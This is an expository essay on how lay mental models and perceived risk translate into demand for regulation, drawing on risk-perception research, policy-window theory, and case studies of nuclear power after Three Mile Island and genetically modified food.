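# How Lay Mental Models of AI Shape Public Demand for AI Regulation

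## Mental models, perceived risk and policy windows

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain it and predict what it will do. People who have never studied artificial intelligence (AI) still have mental models of what it is, who controls it and how it might hurt someone. These models affect how dangerous people think AI is, and perhaps whether they want governments to regulate it. Psychologists who study risk began asking such questions about older technologies in the 1970s. Researchers who study how people use software took them up later, and political scientists have their own theories about when a public worry turns into a law.

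### Mental models and folk theories

The causal beliefs in a mental model let people predict what will follow from an event. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (2021), a paper on a way of recording such beliefs, describes them as simplified, sometimes wrong, and liable to change with experience. They can affect where people see danger in AI. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) gives as examples AI as a bodiless, autonomous and sentient being, and AI as a competent assistant that improves its user's work. Someone with the first model can easily imagine an AI refusing an order, while someone with the second will probably look for the danger in whoever gives the orders. People can form either expectation without knowing how engineers train an AI system.

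A folk theory is an informal, often incomplete belief about how a system works, which people piece together from experience, hearsay and the media. French and Hancock define it as an "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides what a person thinks and does with it. By that definition it closely resembles a mental model, and researchers disagree about how causal a folk theory has to be. A more useful distinction is that a mental model lets people imagine a case and work out what the system would do if they changed something. A folk theory may be a single hunch, such as the belief that a phone listens to conversations to pick advertisements, which explains one odd experience and predicts little else. Studies of social media users have found that people often fall back on folk theories when faced with complicated algorithms.

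Researchers also adopted the term "folk theories" for a practical reason. To call someone's mental model wrong, a researcher needs a correct model to compare it with, and outsiders knew too little about how YouTube's recommendation system worked to have one. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) gives this as one of the problems that led researchers to study folk theories, which they can describe without judging their accuracy.

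### The mental models interview

Where a good expert account exists, researchers can compare lay beliefs with it using a well-tried method. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990 because they were frustrated with official leaflets about risk. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that the people who write such leaflets usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, but seldom find out what the public already believes. They add that when a leaflet fails, its writers may conclude that the readers were stupid.

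The method starts with the experts all the same. The researchers draw what they call an influence diagram, in which each factor that affects the outcome is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that knowing the first should change your prediction of the second. Then come the interviews with lay people. The aim, according to Morgan and colleagues in *Mental Models Interviews* (2001), is to get people to talk as much as possible while imposing as little as possible of anyone else's ideas or vocabulary. So the first question is very broad. In interviews from the early 1990s, which Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, recall, it was simply "tell us about climate change". People brought up the ozone hole and aerosol spray cans, and hardly ever energy use. A questionnaire that offered energy use as one of the answers would have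 hidden this, because structured questions can hand people the very idea that the researcher wants to test for. (Anyone reading a poll about AI should keep that in mind.)

Ten to fifteen interviews often reveal the most common beliefs but are far too few to show how common they are, so researchers follow them with a larger survey. They then compare the lay beliefs with the expert diagram and look for omissions or mistakes in either.

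One example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the soil and collects in houses. Householders can usually fix the problem without much trouble. But Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff recall in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that many of the people the Carnegie Mellon group interviewed thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the poisons at a toxic waste site. For people who believe their house is contaminated for good, a test can only bring bad news. Telling them that radon is dangerous would not correct that belief.

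Comparing lay and expert mental models can also correct the experts. In Kenya, farmers were rejecting a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses that would have reduced food poisoning. The experts learned from interviews that consumers feared the chemicals in the dip and did not want to buy the birds. The right response was to add a node for this concern to the expert diagram.

This makes the method harder to apply to AI than to radon. Scientists know where radon comes from and how to get rid of it. When experts disagree about how a technology would cause harm, a difference between a lay person's mental model and any one expert's is weak evidence that the lay person is wrong.

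### Perceived risk

Experts and lay people can also disagree about how much a hazard matters. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. Polls from around the same time, which Bostrom cites in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), ranked radon much lower. The public worried most about chemical waste and water pollution.

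Experts usually use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its size. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, which also reflects their feelings about the hazard and their values. The two differ partly because people overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind, such as those often in the news. But error can't explain the whole gap. Bostrom notes that lay people can rank hazards roughly correctly by yearly deaths, but when asked how *risky* the same hazards are, they also consider other factors, such as whether many people could die at once.

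Experts also disagree with one another. In one survey she describes, life scientists rated nuclear power and radioactive waste as riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those working as business consultants. The size of the gap found in a survey can therefore depend on who is counted as an expert.

Much of what researchers know about those "other things" comes from psychometric studies, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities, such as how voluntary the exposure is or how well science understands it. The researchers then use statistics to combine qualities that rise and fall together into a few groups, and check which groups go with perceived risk. Two groups have become standard. Dread risk covers harm that is catastrophic, uncontrollable, involuntary and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk covers harm that is new, unobservable, delayed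 and not yet understood by science. Which qualities belong to which group varies somewhat. In the early study by Fischhoff and colleagues that Bostrom summarises, control went with familiarity, not dread.

### Concern, demand and salience

People who rate AI as very risky are expressing concern, which is distinct from both demand for regulation and salience. Demand for regulation is a stated wish for more or stricter rules. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people want government to deal with. Reports on polls often read more than concern into a high risk rating.

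Concern, demand and salience each need their own survey question. "How worried are you about AI?" measures concern, and "Should the government regulate AI more strictly?" measures demand. To measure salience, a pollster has to have people weigh AI against issues such as prices, crime and health care, for instance by asking them to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list.

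Fear of a risk, support for regulating it and willingness to vote on it need not go together. A homeowner who is afraid of radon may call a contractor without wanting any legislation. Someone who has barely thought about AI may still tell a pollster they support stricter rules, because agreeing takes no effort. A politician who sees 70 percent support for a rule may safely ignore it if almost nobody will base their vote on it.

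Mistaken mental models can also lead people to demand ineffective regulation. Bostrom gives the example of people who blamed spray cans for global warming and were ready to support a ban on spray cans, which would have done little about the warming.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a study by Schiff (2024) of social media and the US Congress. It found that public attention to AI influenced policymakers' attention when people discussed AI's economic side, but not when they discussed its ethics, even though policymakers were themselves paying more attention to ethics. Posting about an issue is only a rough measure of how highly people rank it, so this is not quite a finding about salience. Still, it suggests that lawmakers respond to some kinds of public worry and not others.

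### Policy windows and focusing events

The usual account of how an issue gets onto a government's agenda comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run through politics at the same time and largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which analysts, officials and campaigners may have been working on for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream contains elections, party strength, interest groups and what Kingdon called the national mood. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, describe the national mood as the way elected officials perceive the public's preferences. Public demand therefore adds to the national mood only if officials notice it and believe it is real.

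A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass, though many windows close without one. Someone usually has to bring the three together, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They try to persuade others that a proposal they already favour will solve the newly recognised problem. The proposal generally has to exist beforehand, because attention tends to fade before anyone can draft one.

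Kingdon's theory was about how issues reach the agenda, which is only one step towards becoming law. Later scholars have split the policy window in two. In Herweg and colleagues' version, as Signé recounts it, an agenda window produces a proposal, and a decision window then has to open before the proposal becomes law. Vetoes and party numbers matter most in the decision window.

Policy windows often open because of a focusing event, a sudden and widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon thought that a disaster could "simply bowl over everything standing in the way", but he used the term loosely, to cover powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience as well. Thomas Birkland, who compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*, defined it more narrowly. His focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, and the public and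 policymakers learn of them at virtually the same time. They do harm, or reveal that harm is possible, and the harm falls or could fall on a particular place or community. Birkland calls them *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

Sudden, shocking events have a mixed record of changing policy. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress broke a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that this is because, on bitterly contested issues, each camp floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its own solution. They also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after one-off events. The COVID-19 pandemic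 dominated the agenda in Congress, but it did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place, and experts had expected something like it. Harms from AI that build up gradually, such as lost jobs, would not meet the definition either.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (2024), report the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on their definitions. This makes it too easy to look back at a law that passed and conclude that a policy window must have been open. A fair test needs signs that are visible whether or not a law follows, such as a recent shock, a proposal that is technically workable and affordable, and weak organised opposition.

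### From mental model to law

Together, these ideas suggest that a mental model gives rise to concern, concern leads to demand for regulation, and that demand helps produce a law if a policy window opens. Climate research cited in *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* provides some evidence for the early part of this path, finding that people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policy they preferred. That is a correlation between beliefs and preferences, though, and it doesn't show that those preferences lead to laws.

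Any step between people's mental models and regulation can fail. People may have a detailed picture of a hazard but feel little concern, or they may worry much less than experts do, as many Americans did about radon in the 1980s. Those who are worried may prefer to protect themselves, or doubt that officials would do any better than the companies. If people do want rules, the issue may rank too low to give politicians a reason to act, or there may be no workable proposal when the issue gets attention. Even with a proposal ready and the public watching, opponents may have the votes to stop it.

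Officials and interest groups can also get a law passed on a subject that most voters have never heard of, in which case public opinion explains very little. Events and policy debates can also shape public beliefs, as when an accident or the argument over a bill gives people their first clear picture of a technology. So the presence of a worried public and a strict law in the same country does not show that the worry produced the law. Showing that requires evidence of what people believed, what they asked for, how much they cared, and what lawmakers were responding to when they voted.

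## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water, and about half of its core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped and nobody died at the time, but regulators tightened the rules for the whole American nuclear industry, and no utility ordered another reactor for almost thirty years. People in the industry often blamed an ignorant and frightened public. Psychologists had already begun to measure that fear, and nuclear power was the most extreme case in their early surveys. That makes it a good case for testing whether fear of a technology leads to stricter rules.

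### How the surveys worked

The surveys were a response to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who tried in 1969 to infer how much risk people accept from the risks they already run. He concluded that people will accept about 1,000 times more risk from something voluntary, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them with the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr's method assumes society has already found roughly the right balance between risk and benefit. The three psychologists did not want to assume that, so in 1978 they and two colleagues published a study that asked people directly how much risk they would accept.

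The original study's 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who later repeated the study, describe its procedure in *What makes risk acceptable*. Each participant considered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some judged how much each one benefited society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. Those judging risk ranked the items, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 200 meant 20 times as risky. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to become.

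Finally, everyone rated the 30 items on nine seven-point scales. Four covered how voluntarily people take on the risk, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, and how well scientists understand it. The other five covered how far skill or care can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or many at once, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

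The researchers averaged the answers, which left them with a table of 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns, one for each scale. Many of the columns rose and fell together. Hazards that people thought voluntary, for example, also tended to seem controllable and well understood. Factor analysis is a way of finding a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of such a table. With two factors, it approximates a hazard's standardised rating on any one scale as

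rating ≈ a₁F₁ + a₂F₂

Here F₁ and F₂ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a₁ and a₂, called loadings, measure how closely that scale follows each factor. The share of the variation in the table that a factor accounts for is the sum of its nine squared loadings divided by nine. In 1978 this was 59 percent (5.30 ÷ 9) for what researchers later called unknown risk and 21 percent (1.91 ÷ 9) for dread risk. The names are interpretations that researchers chose after seeing which scales had high loadings.

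In the early data, the qualities that went most closely with perceived risk were dread and the likelihood that an accident would be fatal.

In 1987 Slovic reviewed this research in the journal *Science* and presented a larger map of 81 hazards that people had rated on 18 qualities. The extra qualities included whether the harm was fairly shared and whether it threatened future generations. The same two factors appeared. Slovic and colleagues report that the higher a hazard scored on dread risk on this map, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more they wanted strict regulation. This is fairly direct evidence that how people picture a hazard is linked to their demand for regulation, although that demand was measured only by questionnaire ratings.

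### Where nuclear power falls on the map

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared the League members with college students, members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 experts. The experts worked in risk assessment generally, so most were not reactor specialists. The table shows how each group ranked some of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest.

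| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

Even then, the public did not share a single view of nuclear power. The business people in the Active Club were much less worried about it than the League members or the students, but all three lay groups ranked it well above 20th, where the experts placed it.

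Part of the gap reflects the different meanings of "risk" that Bostrom described. The experts' risk scores closely followed estimates of yearly deaths, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Many lay people also feared an enormous disaster. When the researchers asked how many deaths to expect from nuclear power in a disastrous year, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

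The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and that the odds against it in any one year were about two million to one. In 1978, months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a review group appointed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, concluded that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. The difference between the study's figures and the public's is therefore not a reliable measure of the public's error.

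Nuclear power also scored at or near the worst end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and probably fatal, and thought that neither science nor the people exposed understood them well. This gave it very high scores for both dread risk and unknown risk. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, scored very differently. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) notes that the public still regards nuclear power and nuclear waste as very risky but worries much less about X-rays and radon, while most radiation experts see these risks quite differently. So radiation alone can't explain the fear. Slovic thinks that people's acceptance of a risk depends partly on whether they trust those who manage it. Patients mostly choose to have X-rays and know who is giving them.

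### The same survey 35 years later

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the same list to Americans recruited online and kept the answers of 75. The rankings had hardly changed since the earlier study, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit (1 would mean identical rankings). Nuclear power ranked second for risk, behind handguns.

Dread risk now accounted for 37 percent of the variation in the ratings, up from 21 percent, and people's ratings of control and voluntariness had become more closely tied to it. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe this as a greater influence of dread, but it means that dread accounts for more of the differences among the nine ratings, not that it has more effect on perceived risk. The combined dread factor did predict perceived risk, but when the other eight scales were included, the single question about dread did not. With 30 hazards and nine heavily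 overlapping scales, it is hard to separate the effect of any one scale.

In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both factors, dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked only 10th out of 30 on unknown risk, but its dread rating was still the highest on the list, two years after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small, and too different from each other, for more than a rough comparison.

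A 1978 finding that matters more for regulation did not replicate in 2013. In the original study, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants rated handguns the riskiest, yet on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. The share of judgments that an activity should be safer also fell, from 50 to 26 percent. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably because many of the activities have become safer, partly through regulation. Participants did want nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, but a high risk rating alone would not have predicted that.

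### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thinks much of this research is misleading. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that the model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. He says that novelty matters little, and that researchers have measured dread badly and exaggerated its importance. The many successful replications do not persuade him, because almost all of them used the same method.

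One problem with that method is that it averages people's ratings before analyzing them, which removes the differences between people. Suppose people disagree about how dreadful nuclear power is, but their dread has little to do with how risky they think it is. The average ratings for dread and risk could still both be high for nuclear power and low for bicycles. Across 30 hazards, the averages would then correlate strongly, even though one person's dread of nuclear power would barely predict how risky that person thinks it is.

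Slovic and colleagues found that, across the 30 hazards, average dread had a correlation of 0.68 with average perceived risk, accounting for about 46 percent of the variation (0.68 squared). When they compared 95 lay people's ratings of nuclear power alone, the correlation was 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation. For bicycles it was 0.07.

Slovic and colleagues published this comparison in the 1980s, before Sjöberg's paper, and it already contains much of the response to that paper's criticism. Individual answers include careless mistakes that averaging removes. And if almost everyone dreads nuclear power, dread can't explain why some people rate it as riskier than others do. To get around this, Gardner and colleagues recruited people they expected to disagree, including Sierra Club environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Across these 367 people, they found many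 of the relationships that earlier studies had found across hazards. Slovic and colleagues nevertheless called their own results only modest support for applying the theory to individuals.

The two-factor map seems to help explain why people in general fear nuclear power more than X-rays, but it seems much worse at explaining why one person fears nuclear power and their neighbour doesn't. Anyone trying to predict who will campaign or vote against a technology needs to understand these individual differences.

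Sjöberg also disputes the common view that experts judge risks objectively and lay people judge them emotionally. He finds that experts rate risks much as the public does, except that they see the risks they are responsible for assessing or managing as drastically smaller. If so, a gap between expert and public perceptions may partly reflect the experts' jobs, not only their greater knowledge.

### Feelings about risk and benefit

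Perceived risk also depends on whether people like a technology. In the real world, an activity with large benefits may be safe or dangerous, but one with small benefits is rarely very dangerous, because society would probably ban it. Risk and benefit should therefore tend to rise together, but people often see less benefit in the things they consider riskier. Someone who thinks nuclear power is very risky will probably also think it is not much use.

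*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains this by the affect heuristic. Affect here means a feeling that something is good or bad. Weighing a technology's risks and benefits separately is hard, so people use their overall feeling about it to judge both.

They reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on their feelings. In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, and about half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The average correlation between risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. For nuclear power plants, the correlations were −0.30 and −0.07, respectively. These results fit the theory, but the sample was small. When the researchers calculated a correlation within each student's ratings instead, the difference between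 the groups was only borderline statistically significant.

Their second experiment tested this more directly by giving people information about only risks or only benefits and checking whether their view of the other changed. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants first rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a short text about each technology and gave both ratings again. Depending on the group, all three texts stressed high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit texts contained nothing about safety, so if people judged risk purely analytically, their risk ratings should not have changed.

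Reading about a technology's high benefits made people rate its risks lower. Reading about high risks also made them rate the benefits lower, and reading about low risks made them rate the benefits higher. But reading that the benefits were low did not make the technology seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues point out that these results don't prove feelings are responsible, since nobody has shown that a change in feeling causes the other rating to change. People might be reasoning, for instance, that nobody would build something dangerous without a good reason.

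The inverse link also does not appear in every survey. The 1978 survey found little relationship between risk and benefit across its 30 items, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. This may be because one group of people rated risks and another rated benefits in those surveys, so no one person's feelings could affect both answers.

### Accidents as signals

The accident at Three Mile Island gave people new, emotionally charged information about nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues thought this information explained the reaction more than the damage did. An accident's signal value is how much people think it reveals about the chance of similar or worse accidents in future. People learn nothing new about buses when one skids on ice, but they may conclude from a partial meltdown that nobody understands reactors well enough to control them.

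They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. In one, a meteorite hit a stadium and killed 4,000 people. In another, a reactor core partly melted and killed one person. The women's ratings of suffering and grief rose with the number of deaths. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort and money should go into preventing another such accident, rose with how informative the accident was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

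In a second study, 78 students imagined an accident that killed one or two people, for each of 30 hazards, and rated how much it would serve as a warning to society. These ratings of signal value correlated 0.58 with dread risk and 0.71 with unknown risk, the two factors on the map. Combining the factors gave a correlation of 0.92, as expected if each contributes separately. So a small accident seems most alarming when it involves a technology that people both dread and think nobody fully understands.

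Three Mile Island shouldn't count as a successful prediction of this theory, because the researchers developed the idea of signal value partly to explain the accident. The students in the later study had also lived through the news about it, so their answers about reactors may reflect the country's reaction as much as explain it.

Signal value also leaves out how people learned about the accident. Most Americans heard about it from television, newspapers or people they knew. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework in which each scientist, official, journalist, campaigner or friend who passes on news about a hazard can make it seem more or less alarming. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is accurate. Open disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the danger, and people remember vivid images. During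 the accident, for example, the news media reported that a hydrogen bubble might explode within two days and blow the head off the reactor.

In the second stage, people and institutions act on what they have heard, and their actions have further effects. According to Kasperson and colleagues, the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to tougher regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors around the world. Some responses may have added to the danger, because operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and these are the riskiest parts of running a reactor. The process can also lead society to respond less than the technical risk would justify, as with radon or driving without a seat belt.

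Kasperson and colleagues called the social amplification of risk a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict which hazards alarm people. As it stands, it is a list of places to look for an explanation. Almost any reaction to an accident can be described afterwards as amplification or attenuation, and calling a reaction amplified requires some idea of what a proportionate one would have been.

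### Did fear stop construction?

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so public fear caused by the accident cannot have started the decline. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. By the time of the accident they had also cancelled dozens of earlier orders, and none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and 1978 was ever finished. The country ended up with about 100 reactors, although government forecasters in 1973 had expected 1,000 by the end of the century.

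Much of this had economic causes. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew far more slowly than utilities had planned, so they needed fewer power stations of any kind. High interest rates made reactors especially expensive, because they cost a great deal to build and earn nothing until they are running. Construction costs had also been rising for years.

But fear may have been one reason costs were climbing. In the early 1970s, opponents fought reactors in court and at licensing hearings, and regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes to plants that were half built. Each delay added interest. Because orders fell before 1979, the accident can't have been the original cause of the decline, but public opposition could have been. Most polls in the mid-1970s found more Americans in favour of nuclear power than against it, which is evidence against a general public revolt.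 The opposition that raised costs in those years came from organised groups who knew how to use the courts and the licensing process.

The accident made things worse for the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, and then required better training, changes to control rooms and proper emergency plans. It already had the legal power to do most of this, so safety advocates did not have to wait for a chance to get legislation through Congress. Utilities still completed more than 40 reactors after 1979, mostly late and far over budget.

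Local fear could keep a plant from operating when the law gave officials a way to act on it. At Shoreham on Long Island, a utility spent over 5 billion dollars on a reactor and finished it in the 1980s. Rules adopted after Three Mile Island made an evacuation plan a condition of operating, but county and state officials refused to take part in one, and the plant never sold power commercially.

At most, one can argue that public fear of nuclear power raised the cost of a technology that was already becoming hard to afford. France also had an anti-nuclear movement, but its state-owned utility kept building reactors through the 1980s, with government backing and fewer ways for opponents to delay construction.

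### Support in 2025

American support for nuclear power has risen since 2016, which suggests that dread of it is not permanent. Gallup found that 61 percent of Americans favoured using nuclear energy to generate electricity in 2025, up from 44 percent in 2016 and one point below the record it measured in 2010. The Pew Research Center asked instead about building more nuclear plants, and found 59 percent in favour in 2025, up from 43 percent in 2020. In 2024 the owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft.

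People who support nuclear power may fear a meltdown as much as before but have decided that cheap electricity, energy security or lower carbon emissions are worth the risk. They may instead have come to see the risk as smaller, as one would expect from the experiments on risk and benefit if they had been hearing more about the benefits. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeating the old rating scales on a large sample, because polls of support don't include them.

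A high dread score in one survey is a poor predictor of what people will accept ten years later. Public support for nuclear power can rise or fall quickly, and it fell by 18 points between 2010 and 2016. Regulation changes more slowly. Reactors in the United States still operate under requirements introduced in the months after the Three Mile Island accident, regardless of current public opinion.

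## Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. Companies began selling it in the mid-1990s, and it has caused no accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Scientific reviews have repeatedly found approved GM foods as safe to eat as their conventional equivalents. Yet the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops for more than five years, and its farmers still grow very few. In the United States, most of the maize and soybeans farmers plant are GM. Fear of harm explains only part of the opposition, because many people also thought GM food was morally wrong or couldn't see what it was for.

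### Scientists and the American public

In January 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. In *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) point out that this was the widest gap on any issue Pew tested, wider than those on climate change and human evolution. AAAS members come from every field of science, so most were not specialists in GM crops.

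In 2016 Pew changed its question and asked whether GM food was better for people's health than other food, worse, or no different. Thirty-nine percent said worse, compared with 57 percent who had called it unsafe in the earlier survey. The Genetic Literacy Project, in *Pew survey* (2016), treated this as a sharp improvement, but the new wording could account for much of it. People with vague doubts may choose "unsafe" when the only alternative is "safe", but "no different" when that is an option. Both surveys are about ten years old.

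Many people who disagreed with scientists about the safety of GM food did not know they disagreed. In *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?*, Collins describes Pew's finding that the public thought scientists were divided on the question. Pew also found, in *Public Opinion About Food* (2015), that people tended to doubt whether scientists clearly understood the health effects of GM food.

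### Missing benefits

*GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) draws on group discussions in ten European countries. The participants seldom talked about risk as a probability. They asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were full and the food was already good. If GM food had no point, they saw no reason to accept whatever risk might come with it. The same people were generally positive about medical uses of biotechnology. Gaskell and colleagues therefore questioned the reasoning of companies and regulators, who often took the benefits of GM food for granted and concluded that opponents must be overestimating the risks.

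Most of the first GM crops were designed to tolerate weedkillers or resist insects. These traits helped farmers and seed companies but made no difference that shoppers could taste.

Gaskell and colleagues then looked for the same attitude in a 1999 survey of 17 European countries. They sorted people by whether they agreed that GM food "will bring benefits to many people" and whether they thought it posed a risk to future generations.

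| Saw benefits | Saw risks | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| No | No | 6% | 27% |
| No | Yes | 62% | 17% |

People who saw both risks and benefits were about twice as likely to support GM food as people who saw neither. If fear of harm were the main obstacle to support, one would expect the reverse. However, the percentages leave out anyone who was neutral or didn't know, and the analysis covers only 4,524 of the roughly 17,000 people in the survey.

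Risk also seemed to matter less to people who saw no benefit. Among those who strongly agreed that GM food was beneficial, support differed by about 0.7 points between people who saw the least risk and those who saw the most. Among those who saw no benefit, the difference was about 0.3 points. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that people consider the benefit first and, if they find none, reject the product without thinking much about its risks. They compare GM food with mobile phones, which people kept buying despite frequent health scares because phones were useful.

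The statistical evidence for this two-step process is thin. Allowing the effect of perceived risk to vary with perceived benefit raised the share of variation that the model explained from 27.0 to only 27.3 percent. Most people who saw no benefit also opposed GM food already, so worry about risk could not lower their support much further. And since judgments of risk and benefit tend to move together, some people may have denied the benefits because they already disliked GM food. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that few Europeans supported GM food unless they thought it benefited someone.

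### Refusal whatever the consequences

Some opponents say that no benefit would change their minds. In 2013 Scott and colleagues surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the national population in age, gender and income. They asked whether respondents opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 percent were opposed, and 71 percent of those opponents also agreed with the statement about prohibition. Scott and colleagues call this last group, which made up 46 percent of the sample, absolutists.

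Psychologists use the term "protected values" for moral rules that people refuse to trade against other goods, such as a ban on selling human organs. Scott and colleagues suspected that disgust led some people, whom they called absolutists, to treat opposition to GM food as a protected value. They asked participants to imagine scenes such as a woman eating tomatoes that scientists had modified to stay fresh longer, and to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Absolutists were also more easily disgusted by things unrelated to GM food. Scott and colleagues think the disgust comes from a feeling that GM food is contaminated and violates nature. They believe people on the political left and right share this feeling for different reasons.

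But disgust was a weak predictor of what people wanted governments to do. When Scott and colleagues compared influences on support for legal restrictions, such as a ban on selling GM food, perceived risk had a standardised weight of 0.55 and disgust only 0.12. Perceived benefits and trust in institutions made no detectable difference. Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein used results like these in their reply, *No Absolutism Here* (2016). They calculated that perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did, and concluded that the survey had not found any real absolutists. Inbar, Scott and Rozin rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* (2016). Other critics argue that people mostly feel worry and suspicion about GM food, and rarely disgust.

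People can take an absolute position in a survey without giving anything up. In the same study, 72 percent of respondents were absolutists about fishing methods that kill dolphins. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that many American opponents of GM food probably eat GM maize and soybeans regularly in packaged food, perhaps without knowing it.

A better test is whether absolutists respond to arguments. In a pilot study with 355 people, some read ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before they answered the questions about prohibition. The rest read the arguments afterwards. Absolutists made up 29 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. In a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*,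 the same three psychologists reported that opposition responded to arguments aimed at the moral objection.

In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) surveyed 1,599 people. Among opponents of genetically engineered food, 93 percent in France, 87 percent in Germany and 81 percent in the United States said they would ban it whatever its risks and benefits. These opponents were also more willing than others to campaign against it. Their willingness to campaign matters more for regulation than the exact emotion they feel, because politicians hear from people who campaign.

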